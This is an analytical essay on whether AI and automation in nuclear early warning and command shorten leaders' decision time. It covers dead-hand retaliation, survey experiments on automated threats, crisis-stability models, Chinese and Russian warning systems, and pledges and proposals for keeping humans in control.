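Algorithms of different designs can easily share a weakness. Developers would probably train them all on simulated attacks, and the algorithms would all receive data from the same sensors. Test data like that of 1979 could therefore fool all three at once.

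Lowther and McGiffin point out that about three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 have caused no nuclear explosion, thanks to redundant safety features. They also want to keep dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. That rule would help more than adding algorithms that read the same satellite data. It might have stopped the 1979 false alarm, provided that the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors and that the software checked each sensor directly. It would not stop the software from misjudging where real missiles were going.

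Requiring all three algorithms to agree also makes retaliation less certain. If each recognizes 98 percent of real attacks and their errors are unrelated, all three will recognize the same attack only about 94 percent of the time. A person has to resolve the other cases, but that person may be dead after a decapitating strike. An attacker would need to confuse only one algorithm to prevent an automatic response. Requiring only two of the three to agree would make the system easier to fool with a false attack.

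### Threats that leave something to chance

Automatic retaliation can also make a threat more believable to a rival. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute may not be convincing, since carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such a leader could still apply pressure by raising the risk that war would start without a deliberate decision. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

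*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Thomas Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber wants something from the other and threatens to jump. The threat is hard to believe because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, where either might slip, the second may give in. Giving a computer control of nuclear weapons is a way of moving toward the edge, because a computer won't hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone programs it to.

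This reasoning matters less for deterring a first strike, because the threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland is already quite believable. A country that has just suffered a massive nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, so an attacker could in theory doubt that it would, but few governments would bet their survival on that doubt. Automation could add more credibility to threats that would otherwise seem like bluffs, including threats that support an invasion.

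### The experiments with British citizens and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested such a threat. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

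Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft being sent into action. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

The first study surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled threat. They were also more willing to back down, with 20 percent strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. In both groups, more than 40 percent still supported crossing it.

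The wording may have increased the effect, because the automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

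In an October 2024 survey, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten people. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases.

A simple model of the choice shows why this is puzzling. Let p be the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, L the loss from a nuclear attack and S the cost of backing down. Backing down is the better choice when

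p × L > S

With made-up values of 100 for L and 45 for S, a person should back down once p exceeds 45 percent. Adding 12.3 points to p would change the decision only for people whose estimate had been between about 33 and 45 percent, which may be why many members of the public didn't change their minds. But the MPs' average p didn't change.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also be easier to justify to voters when the threat is automated and unprecedented, which would lower S. The study didn't test either explanation. The MPs also saw the two versions side by side, so some may have reacted to the contrast between them.

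In the first study, the automated threat raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken Russian launch by more than 13 points, but it made no significant difference among MPs. Perhaps MPs assumed that Russia would test such a system carefully before turning it on.

These experiments are about coercion, the use of threats to make another state act or refrain from acting. In them, Russia was the invader and threatened to use nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional forces. No participant had to consider a nuclear first strike against a country that would retaliate automatically, so the results can't show that a system like Lowther and McGiffin's would deter such a strike. They do suggest that a dead hand built for defense could also help a country that wanted to take territory.

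### Bluffing and proof

Participants in the experiments were also told that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, a government would find it hard to know whether this was true. If it saw a 30 percent chance that the system was on and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the rise of 12.3 points would shrink to about 3.7.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect states to be tempted to bluff about having automated retaliation, because they could gain the advantages of the threat without the risk of an accident. Such claims are also open to doubt because leaders usually dislike giving up control. A claim might be easier to believe if it came from a leader who was losing a war or distrusted the military. A public announcement would also put the leader's reputation at stake. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a modest chance that the claim is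 true could make a rival more cautious.

A threat of automatic retaliation may prompt a show of force instead of caution. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, publicly reminded President Trump of the danger of the "legendary" Dead Hand. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to patrol in what he called appropriate areas, according to il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*. This exchange of words and signals included no specific demand that Trump could have accepted or refused, so it is only weak evidence about how an automated threat would work.

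A state could test its system publicly to support its claim that it would retaliate automatically, as the Soviet Union might have done by publicizing the 1984 launch. But a test can show only that the machinery works, and to make the threat fully convincing, the state would also have to prove that nobody could stop it. Soviet officials rejected automatic launch because it might be impossible to stop, so a rival that knew this history might reasonably suspect that any such system had a hidden off switch.

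## How a rival reacts to faster nuclear command

If faster command makes retaliation more certain, it gives a rival a reason not to attack. But the rival may also worry that faster command would help the other side attack first, and a government that expects an attack may strike first itself. Faster command reassures a rival only if the deterrent effect outweighs this fear.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

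Two governments that both prefer peace can each fear an attack mainly because they know the other is afraid. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who understood their situation.

A simple threshold shows when fear would lead a rival to strike. Let F be the rival's loss if it strikes first, S its loss if the other side strikes first, and p its estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. If the rival strikes, it loses F. If it waits, it loses S with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is p × S. Striking first is the better choice when

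p > F/S

F already allows for the chance of retaliation, so surer retaliation raises it. The table uses invented numbers.

| What changes | F | S | Rival strikes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Retaliation becomes surer | 95 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Retaliation becomes surer, and a disarming strike becomes worse | 95 | 160 | 0.59 |
| Only the disarming strike becomes worse | 80 | 160 | 0.50 |

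In the third row, the rival is readier to strike than it was at the start, even though retaliation is more certain. S rises to 160 because the rival would suffer the attack and also lose most of its nuclear forces, leaving it little to bargain with. With F at 95, the technology makes the rival more cautious only if S stays below about 119.

The estimate p can itself grow through fear. Suppose each government sees a 10 percent chance that the other will attack for its own reasons, and then adds a fraction m of the other's estimate, because a frightened rival is more dangerous. Both estimates settle at

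p = 0.1 ÷ (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, p is 20 percent, which is below every threshold in the table. If m is 0.85, p is 67 percent, which is still too low to cause a strike at the starting point but high enough in the third row.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, measures the danger for both sides together by multiplying each side's "penalty for waiting" (S − F in the terms above) by the other's. If both penalties start at 20, the product is 400. If surer retaliation by one side cuts its rival's penalty to 5, the product falls to 100. But if the rival's S also rises to 160, its penalty is 65 and the product is 1,300. The measure covers only attacks made out of fear. By this measure, the early American nuclear monopoly counts as stable, although the Soviet Union could not have retaliated.

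These models leave out a great deal. Few leaders would start a nuclear war just because they put the chance of being attacked at 60 percent, and most could look for a third choice. The threshold is more useful for showing which way an improvement pushes a rival than for predicting when a war would begin.

### Which improvements raise F and which raise S

| Improvement by one side | Main effect on its rival |
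|---|---|
| Communication links that survive an attack | Raises F |
| Backup command posts and aircraft | Raises F |
| Faster warning and launch before impact | Raises F, but may also raise p |
| Tracking of mobile missiles and submarines | Raises S |
| Faster targeting | Raises S |
| Attacks on missiles before launch | Raises S |

Improvements that raise S usually raise p as well. A state that could destroy most of its rival's weapons would have less to fear from attacking, and the rival knows this. Attacking missiles before launch might also raise F a little by protecting some of the forces that would retaliate, but that is unlikely to reassure the rival.

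The rival also can't easily tell which kind of improvement it faces. Software that combines satellite and radar data could help a leader recognize a false alarm or help a planner find mobile launchers. McDonnell and colleagues list the difficulty of judging how AI changes the military balance as one way AI could raise nuclear risk. A government that can't measure its rival's progress may plan for the worst case, so its estimate of S can rise before anyone has built a system that works.

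### How far AI has changed the search for nuclear forces

The clearest recent progress is in tracking ships and aircraft. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency counts more than 510 Chinese surveillance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018. Those in low orbit can image any spot on Earth within 30 minutes. The agency concludes that China has become better at tracking American aircraft carriers and deployed air wings.

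Mobile missiles are harder to follow. A launcher driving at 50 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometers after half an hour, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometers. With an image every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 55 square kilometers. But the launcher can keep moving while the attacking missile is in flight, and a satellite able to photograph any spot still photographs only some of them.

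Machine learning could help most with sorting satellite images. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a Chinese analyst who acknowledged that people can't keep up with the growing number of images needed to track stealth aircraft. Software could search them all, though it would have to handle decoys and camouflage.

Satellite images can fail to show whether a silo holds a missile, even when its exact location is known. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though the Pentagon may have better sensors or human sources.

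A disarming strike also has to find nearly everything at once. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of locating and destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would still be 37 percent. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China could always retaliate with at least some missiles, because it can hide launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges.

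There is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that AI has made submarines easy to find. China may also be making its own submarines harder to reach. The Pentagon believes China has replaced the older missiles on them with a longer-range type, which would let them threaten more targets from waters near China, where its navy can protect them.

AI has made surveillance faster but, judging from public sources, has not made a disarming strike possible. It could still shorten decision time indirectly, because a government that loses confidence in hiding its missiles may decide to launch them on warning instead.

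### China's early-warning counterstrike

China seems to be building the means to do this. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, is the first to give warning times. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the alert. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves 26 or 27 minutes for the radars, the leaders and the launch crews. If the alert took as long for a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, only 8 or 9 minutes would remain.

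The Chinese term for launching in that interval is "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and colleagues report that China probably had five warning satellites by early 2025 and is building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a launch on the spot. It is unclear from Chinese accounts whether the unit was nuclear or conventional.

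This doesn't prove that China has adopted launch on warning as policy. Kristensen and colleagues think China could use the same equipment to disperse its forces and launch them rapidly in a crisis without firing on a warning alone. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) warns that some American officials have assumed the worst, including that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It describes such predictions as possible but not necessarily the most likely.

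In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's arsenal has followed its leaders' judgments about their main adversary since the 1960s. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which many in Washington see as a rush to match the United States. If Zhang is right, American improvements that look threatening in Beijing could lead China to build more missiles and adopt faster launch procedures, which would then look threatening in Washington.

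Most Chinese warheads seem to be in storage, which is an important safeguard. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that about 34 of roughly 620 were deployed. A false alarm on an ordinary day could therefore cause a small launch at most. In a crisis, crews would probably mount many more warheads, which would remove this safeguard at a time when a false alarm would be more believable.

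It is less clear whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree before it launches. Korda thinks the Pentagon's description resembles the American and Russian practice of dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think China probably has no such firm rule. They point to Chinese research on merging data from several sensors into a single assessment, which could make it hard to tell whether a satellite and a radar had each detected the attack. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found more concern about missing an attack than about false alarms. An official publication praised a military research director for removing security measures that slowed command.

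Both views could be correct, since a country can own satellites and radars without requiring both to confirm a warning. Much of Richter and Tom's evidence comes from published research, which may not reflect what duty officers do. They acknowledge that outsiders can't be confident either way. They consider automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 an expert writing in China's main military newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it.

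### Russia's gaps in warning

Russia has much more experience with early warning than China, but its satellites have been unreliable. The last of the Soviet-designed ones stopped working in 2014. Russia launched six replacements, named Tundra, between 2015 and 2022. People who track satellites from the ground have since reported that several no longer correct their orbits, which suggests they have failed. The number still working isn't public.

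Without good satellite coverage, Russia has to rely more on its ground radars, so its leaders get perhaps half the warning time and have less chance to check one kind of sensor against the other. The radars are also vulnerable to conventional attack. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

If Russia still normally waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig believes, these gaps are less dangerous than they seem. But if its leaders chose to launch on warning, patchy satellite coverage would make it hard for them to judge how reliable the data were. An American missile fired from a silo in the United States at China or North Korea could add to the confusion, because it would probably fly over Russia.

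### How alerts can feed each other

In an April 2026 report for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China said that under a nuclear threat its leaders would raise the alert level to prepare for a counterstrike and so deter the enemy. Kristensen and colleagues write that this could involve moving warheads by road and rail from storage to missile brigades.

The United States might see those movements as preparation for an attack. If American software spots the trucks within minutes and raises its estimate of the danger, commanders might disperse bombers and send submarines to sea. Chinese software might then detect the bombers, which Chinese leaders would take as confirmation that they were right to prepare. Both sides would have new evidence that the other is getting ready for war, even though they had taken only precautions.

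Speed matters because it leaves less time for anyone to interrupt this process. In the earlier example, where each government starts at 10 percent and adds 0.85 of the other's estimate, p passes the threshold of 0.59 after 13 rounds. If each round takes six hours because staff have to read reports and hold meetings, that is more than three days. If software updates both estimates every five minutes, it is 65 minutes. Leaders could easily speak by phone within three days, but might not within an hour. If m is 0.5 instead of 0.85, p levels off near 20 percent and faster updates do little harm.

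Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that machine speed could also make a rival miss signs of restraint. A government may want to show resolve while holding its fire for now, and a rival needs time to notice such a mixed message. Leaders also tend to see an adversary as more centralized and disciplined than it is, so they may read a local commander's precaution as part of a plan. Johnson acknowledges that the argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

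A 2026 incident shows how an AI error can start a military operation, although it didn't involve nuclear weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had also used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, so readers had little reason to doubt it.

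People stopped that operation before it reached the ship. But China could have detected the aircraft without knowing that they were there because of a chatbot's mistake, and its response would then have given American analysts a real reason to worry.

### Comparison with the 2010 flash crash

Writers on military AI sometimes compare this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Paul Scharre has popularized the term "flash war" for the military equivalent.

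American regulators traced the crash largely to one investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

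The comparison works well for alerts. The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers, though much of it came from computers reacting to the program's own sales. Warning software could similarly treat a rival's precautions as independent evidence of hostility when the rival was reacting to an alert by the software's own side. In both cases, the combination could fail even if every program worked as designed.

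The comparison with a flash crash works less well for launches. Trading programs made thousands of trades without human approval, while every known nuclear system requires people to approve at least some steps before a launch. There are also far fewer signals to react to, and many, such as a submarine leaving port, take hours. A literal flash war would require both sides to automate the decision to fire.

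In other ways the comparison is too reassuring. The exchange could halt trading for everyone, but no authority can pause two rival militaries. Falling prices eventually attracted buyers, but rising fear in a nuclear crisis doesn't attract anyone with a similar interest in calming it. Nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

### When better warning could calm both sides

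The strongest reason for optimism is that good sensors can show that no attack is under way. Suppose a leader fears there is a 30 percent chance that an attack has begun. If sensors that detect 95 percent of attacks pick up nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. With sensors that detect only half, it falls to about 18 percent. Better coverage makes the absence of a warning more reassuring, but it does not reveal what the rival plans to do later.

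According to Richter and Tom, some Chinese analysts believe AI could improve the data from warning sensors, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Kristensen and colleagues write that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and so less likely to overreact.

Schelling argued in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament. Suppose each side has 20 missiles, each attacking missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying one on the ground, and a country needs 10 survivors to deter. A first strike would leave 4. If each side had 200 missiles, it would leave 40, so both sides would be safer from a first strike with more missiles. This conclusion depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each carried three equally accurate warheads, a first strike would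 leave fewer than 2 of the 200 missiles.

Better warning would calm both sides if it raised F for each while leaving S about the same. With F at 95 and S at 100 on both sides, neither would strike unless it was almost certain that an attack was coming. To get there, each side would have to improve its warning and communications without getting much better at finding the other's missiles, and each would have to believe this about the other. Leaders would also have to use the minutes saved to check the warning.

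The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the satellites and software that improve warning often help with targeting too. Governments could make their intentions easier to judge by explaining how their warning systems work. The Nautilus Institute essay on American warning procedures proposes that nuclear-armed states share them as a minimum starting point. China has shown no interest in talks on notifying the United States of missile launches, according to the Pentagon report that Korda describes.

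A state can also gain from its rival's better warning system. If Russia restored its satellite coverage, its leaders could dismiss more false alarms, and the United States would be safer.

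## Rules and designs that protect the time to judge

Faster machines give a leader more time to judge a warning only if nobody makes the deadline earlier. Nuclear-armed states have made many promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but these mostly concern the decision to launch, and none guarantees a leader a minimum amount of time to decide.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed pledge in August 2022, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects this pledge and later ones. In a May 2026 report for that year's NPT conference, the Trump administration promised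 to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

Taken literally, the word "informing" covers the assessment of a warning and the list of options as well as the launch order. Most other commitments are narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out everything that leads up to the decision. Section 1638 of the US defense law for fiscal year 2025 concerns what happens afterward, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

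Russia's position is less clear. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised that human judgment would play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. In 2024, however, it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. This objection is fair, but Russia's own phrase is no easier to check.

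| Commitment | Covers the information a leader receives | Covers the decision | Covers carrying out the order | Sets a minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | By implication | Yes | No |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | By implication | Yes | No |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No |
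| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make those decisions, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

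### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. A committee had earlier approved the same text by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

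France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution but did not endorse automatic launch. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered for all three, they repeated their 2022 pledge and complained that the resolution gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

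The UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is unusual in mentioning time. Its preamble expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", particularly for the decision to launch, but its operative paragraphs do not mention deadlines. They urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control and to report voluntarily on how they apply them, "without prejudice to national security", so each state can decide how much to reveal.

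The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. In early December 2026, 75 countries at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The pressure for stricter rules therefore comes mostly from countries that have no nuclear command systems of their own.

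### Why these promises are hard to verify

Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. This definition is reasonably clear for a missile silo but much less clear for a warning center, where an officer who has ten seconds to confirm a program's assessment, without seeing the sensor data, is arguably also in the loop.

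According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers have no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and aren't discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. It quotes Admiral Correll's statement to Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to US Strategic Command's mission, where they help analyze large streams of data. This suggests that AI is reaching the "informing" stage first, though it doesn't show that the command uses AI to judge nuclear warnings.

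Even a clear rule would be difficult to verify. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but the images don't show what a program displayed to an officer or whether the officer felt able to disagree. Inspectors could confirm at a command post that a launch requires two people to act, but a programmer could add an automatic mode the following week. Deadlines may be the hardest to verify, because they depend on secret plans and on what officers have practiced.

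Governments can also quietly drop a promise. The State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI included the pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, but the current version doesn't. Kimball therefore wants national laws and international agreements as well as policy statements. A law would be harder to reverse, though it wouldn't solve the problem of verification.

### Comparing ways to gain time

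Several older proposals would do more to protect decision time than any of these pledges. The table compares them with a plan to launch silo-based missiles before impact. On Marsh's timeline, a president facing missiles with a 30-minute flight has to decide by about minute 24 to 27, and a president facing submarine-launched missiles with a 12-minute flight has at most 2.5 minutes to decide.

| Proposal | Time gained | Cost to deterrence | Best objection |
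|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed order that the president can cancel | None to give the order, but the whole delay to cancel it | Some silo-based missiles may be lost | The cancellation may not get through |
| Waiting for detonations | 3 to 6 minutes until impact, then hours | Some silo-based missiles may be lost | Leaders may die before deciding |
| Taking missiles off high alert | Hours to months | No retaliation before impact with those missiles | Both sides may race to restore their alert in a crisis |
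| Planning to retaliate over days | Hours to days | Some silo-based missiles may be lost | Forces and communications must last that long |
| Missile defense and command posts that survive | Hours, if leaders survive | None for the defender | The rival may fear for its own ability to retaliate |
| Keeping submarines farther from the rival's coast | About 13 minutes, if flight time rises from 12 to 25 | Fewer options for a quick strike | A hidden submarine can't prove where it is |
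| Direct crisis link | None, but answers may come sooner | Almost none | An attacker would lie |
| Sharing warning data | None, but alarms may end sooner | Little, though it reveals what sensors can see | An attacker could send false data |

### Orders that a president can cancel

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a posture called "decide under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the president could respond to a warning by ordering a strike that takes place only after a delay. The president would cancel the strike if the warning proved false, but the forces would still have their order if it proved true and the president was dead or out of contact.

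This is a good answer to decapitation. Falcone and colleagues also expect it to deter an enemy that hopes to use a cyberattack alongside a real attack to leave the president too confused to respond. The president could give the order without first resolving the confusion.

The weakness of a delayed launch order is that the cancellation might not arrive. Soviet officials rejected a similar plan for Perimeter, with a time limit, for this reason. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack on several warning systems and then cut communications, but reply that other channels should still work because no warheads would have landed. That is plausible, but a president might also give a delayed order more readily because it seems safe. If a president would launch irreversibly on 1 false alarm in 100 but give a delayed order on 20 in 100, the delayed order would be safer only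 if cancellation failed less than 5 percent of the time.

In a better version, crews would fire only after they had evidence of nuclear explosions. A communications failure alone could then stop a launch but not cause one. This would combine the delayed order with the principle behind Britain's letters of last resort.

Waiting for the first Russian warhead to explode adds only 3 to 6 minutes to the time for judging a warning, but those minutes are unusually valuable because the explosion would prove that the attack is real. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive, contrary to the usual objection that waiting would lose them. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per target after the attack than before it, because many Russian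 silos would already be empty. If these estimates are right, the general in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation greatly overstated the losses from waiting by warning that all the silo-based missiles would be destroyed.

### Taking missiles off high alert

"De-alerting" means changing missiles so that nobody can launch them quickly. Brown and Lewis list measures that range from pinning open a missile's safety switch, which cuts the missile off from outside launch signals, to storing warheads separately. Crews could also cover silos with several meters of soil. Preparing to launch would take hours, days or months, depending on the method, so a president could not launch these missiles in response to a software warning before the incoming warheads hit.

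George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for lower alert levels as candidates, but neither adopted the idea broadly as president. The Obama administration's 2010 review concluded that lowering alert levels could make a crisis less stable, because a rival might attack before the missiles were ready again. If both sides began restoring their forces at the same time, and one needed 24 hours and the other 36, only the first could launch during the 12 hours in between.

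The danger during those 12 hours would depend on what the faster side could destroy. A submarine at sea is hard to find whether or not its missiles are ready, but warheads stored in a few depots would be much easier to destroy. The objection is therefore stronger against removing warheads from silo-based missiles than against delaying launches from submarines.

Supporters of taking nuclear weapons off alert often point to 1991, when Washington and Moscow did so with thousands of warheads. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, doubts in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) that this is much of a precedent. The two sides no longer felt they needed most of the forces involved, and both kept others on alert.

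### Removing the reason to hurry

Ford proposes keeping the ability to launch before impact but reducing the incentive to use it. In the trade-off he describes, de-alerting may lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of deliberate nuclear use, which is partly why the debate stalled. Ford would instead improve missile defenses and make the command network better able to survive, so that leaders could realistically plan to absorb an attack.

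Command posts and radio links that can survive an attack give a rival much less reason to worry than a missile defense does, so they seem the better of the two measures. A defense that could stop 50 warheads would hardly matter against 1,000, but it could stop all the retaliation from a country with 40 left after a first strike. That country might respond by building more missiles or by launching sooner.

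Brown and Lewis propose changing the president's instructions to the military, which currently require a prompt response. The new instructions would require several options, all designed on the assumption that forces might wait days before retaliating. Officers would practice delayed retaliation and would also have to be able to draw up new options to fit the attack. Some missiles could stay on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to confirm the size and origin of an attack.

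This is probably the easiest way to gain a lot of time, because it needs no agreement with a rival and no change to the missiles. It does need a network that works for days after an attack, which is the part of Ford's plan that fits best with it. The main weakness is that a later president could secretly reverse the instructions, so a rival would have little reason to rely on them.

### Distance, direct links and shared data

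Keeping missile submarines farther from their targets lengthens the missiles' flight time, and in the model by Barrett and colleagues it cut the median risk of mistaken war by two-thirds. Each side would have to trust the other to comply, and that trust would probably be weakest in a crisis.

A direct link between leaders doesn't lengthen a missile's flight time, and a simple denial over it is weak evidence. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm alone meant a 9.1 percent chance of attack. If an innocent government would always deny attacking and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, a denial lowers that chance only to 8.7 percent. An explanation that the other side can check is far more useful. In 1995, a call giving the Norwegian rocket's launch site and planned course would have let Russian radar operators compare that course with their own tracking.

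Sharing warning data would make such checks routine. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange information on missile launches and considered a jointly run center for it. According to Brown and Lewis, the center never opened, and the Obama administration had little success reviving the idea. An attacker could send false data, so neither side could rely on the center to rule out an attack by the other. The center would be more useful after a launch by a third country, when neither Washington nor Moscow would normally have a reason to deceive the other.

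### Design rules for automated warning

Designers can protect decision time by keeping the sensors independent. Satellites and radars should have separate software, preferably from different developers, and officers should see each result before any program combines them. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a warning and can no longer see the raw data because a new machine-learning system hides it. Machine learning doesn't require that design, since a program can combine the readings and still display the originals.

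Another sensible rule is that software may delay a launch or flag doubts about it, but never hasten it. A program could flag that sunlight might have caused a false satellite warning, or recommend waiting for radar data. It would not be allowed to raise the alert level, start launch preparations or make staff ask the president for a decision sooner. It could finish its analysis faster, provided that the people checking the warning got the minutes saved.

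Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" that block any step toward nuclear use that a human has not approved. He would also keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and ban AI from selecting targets, both in war plans and after a nuclear war has begun.

The targeting ban is more debatable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay on Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, suggests that when a president has only minutes to decide, AI could help compare the military effects and civilian harm of different strikes. This might prevent a needlessly destructive choice, but it could also make a quick strike feel well considered when nobody had confirmed that an attack was under way. Allowing such a tool only after nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack would keep much of the benefit and avoid that danger.

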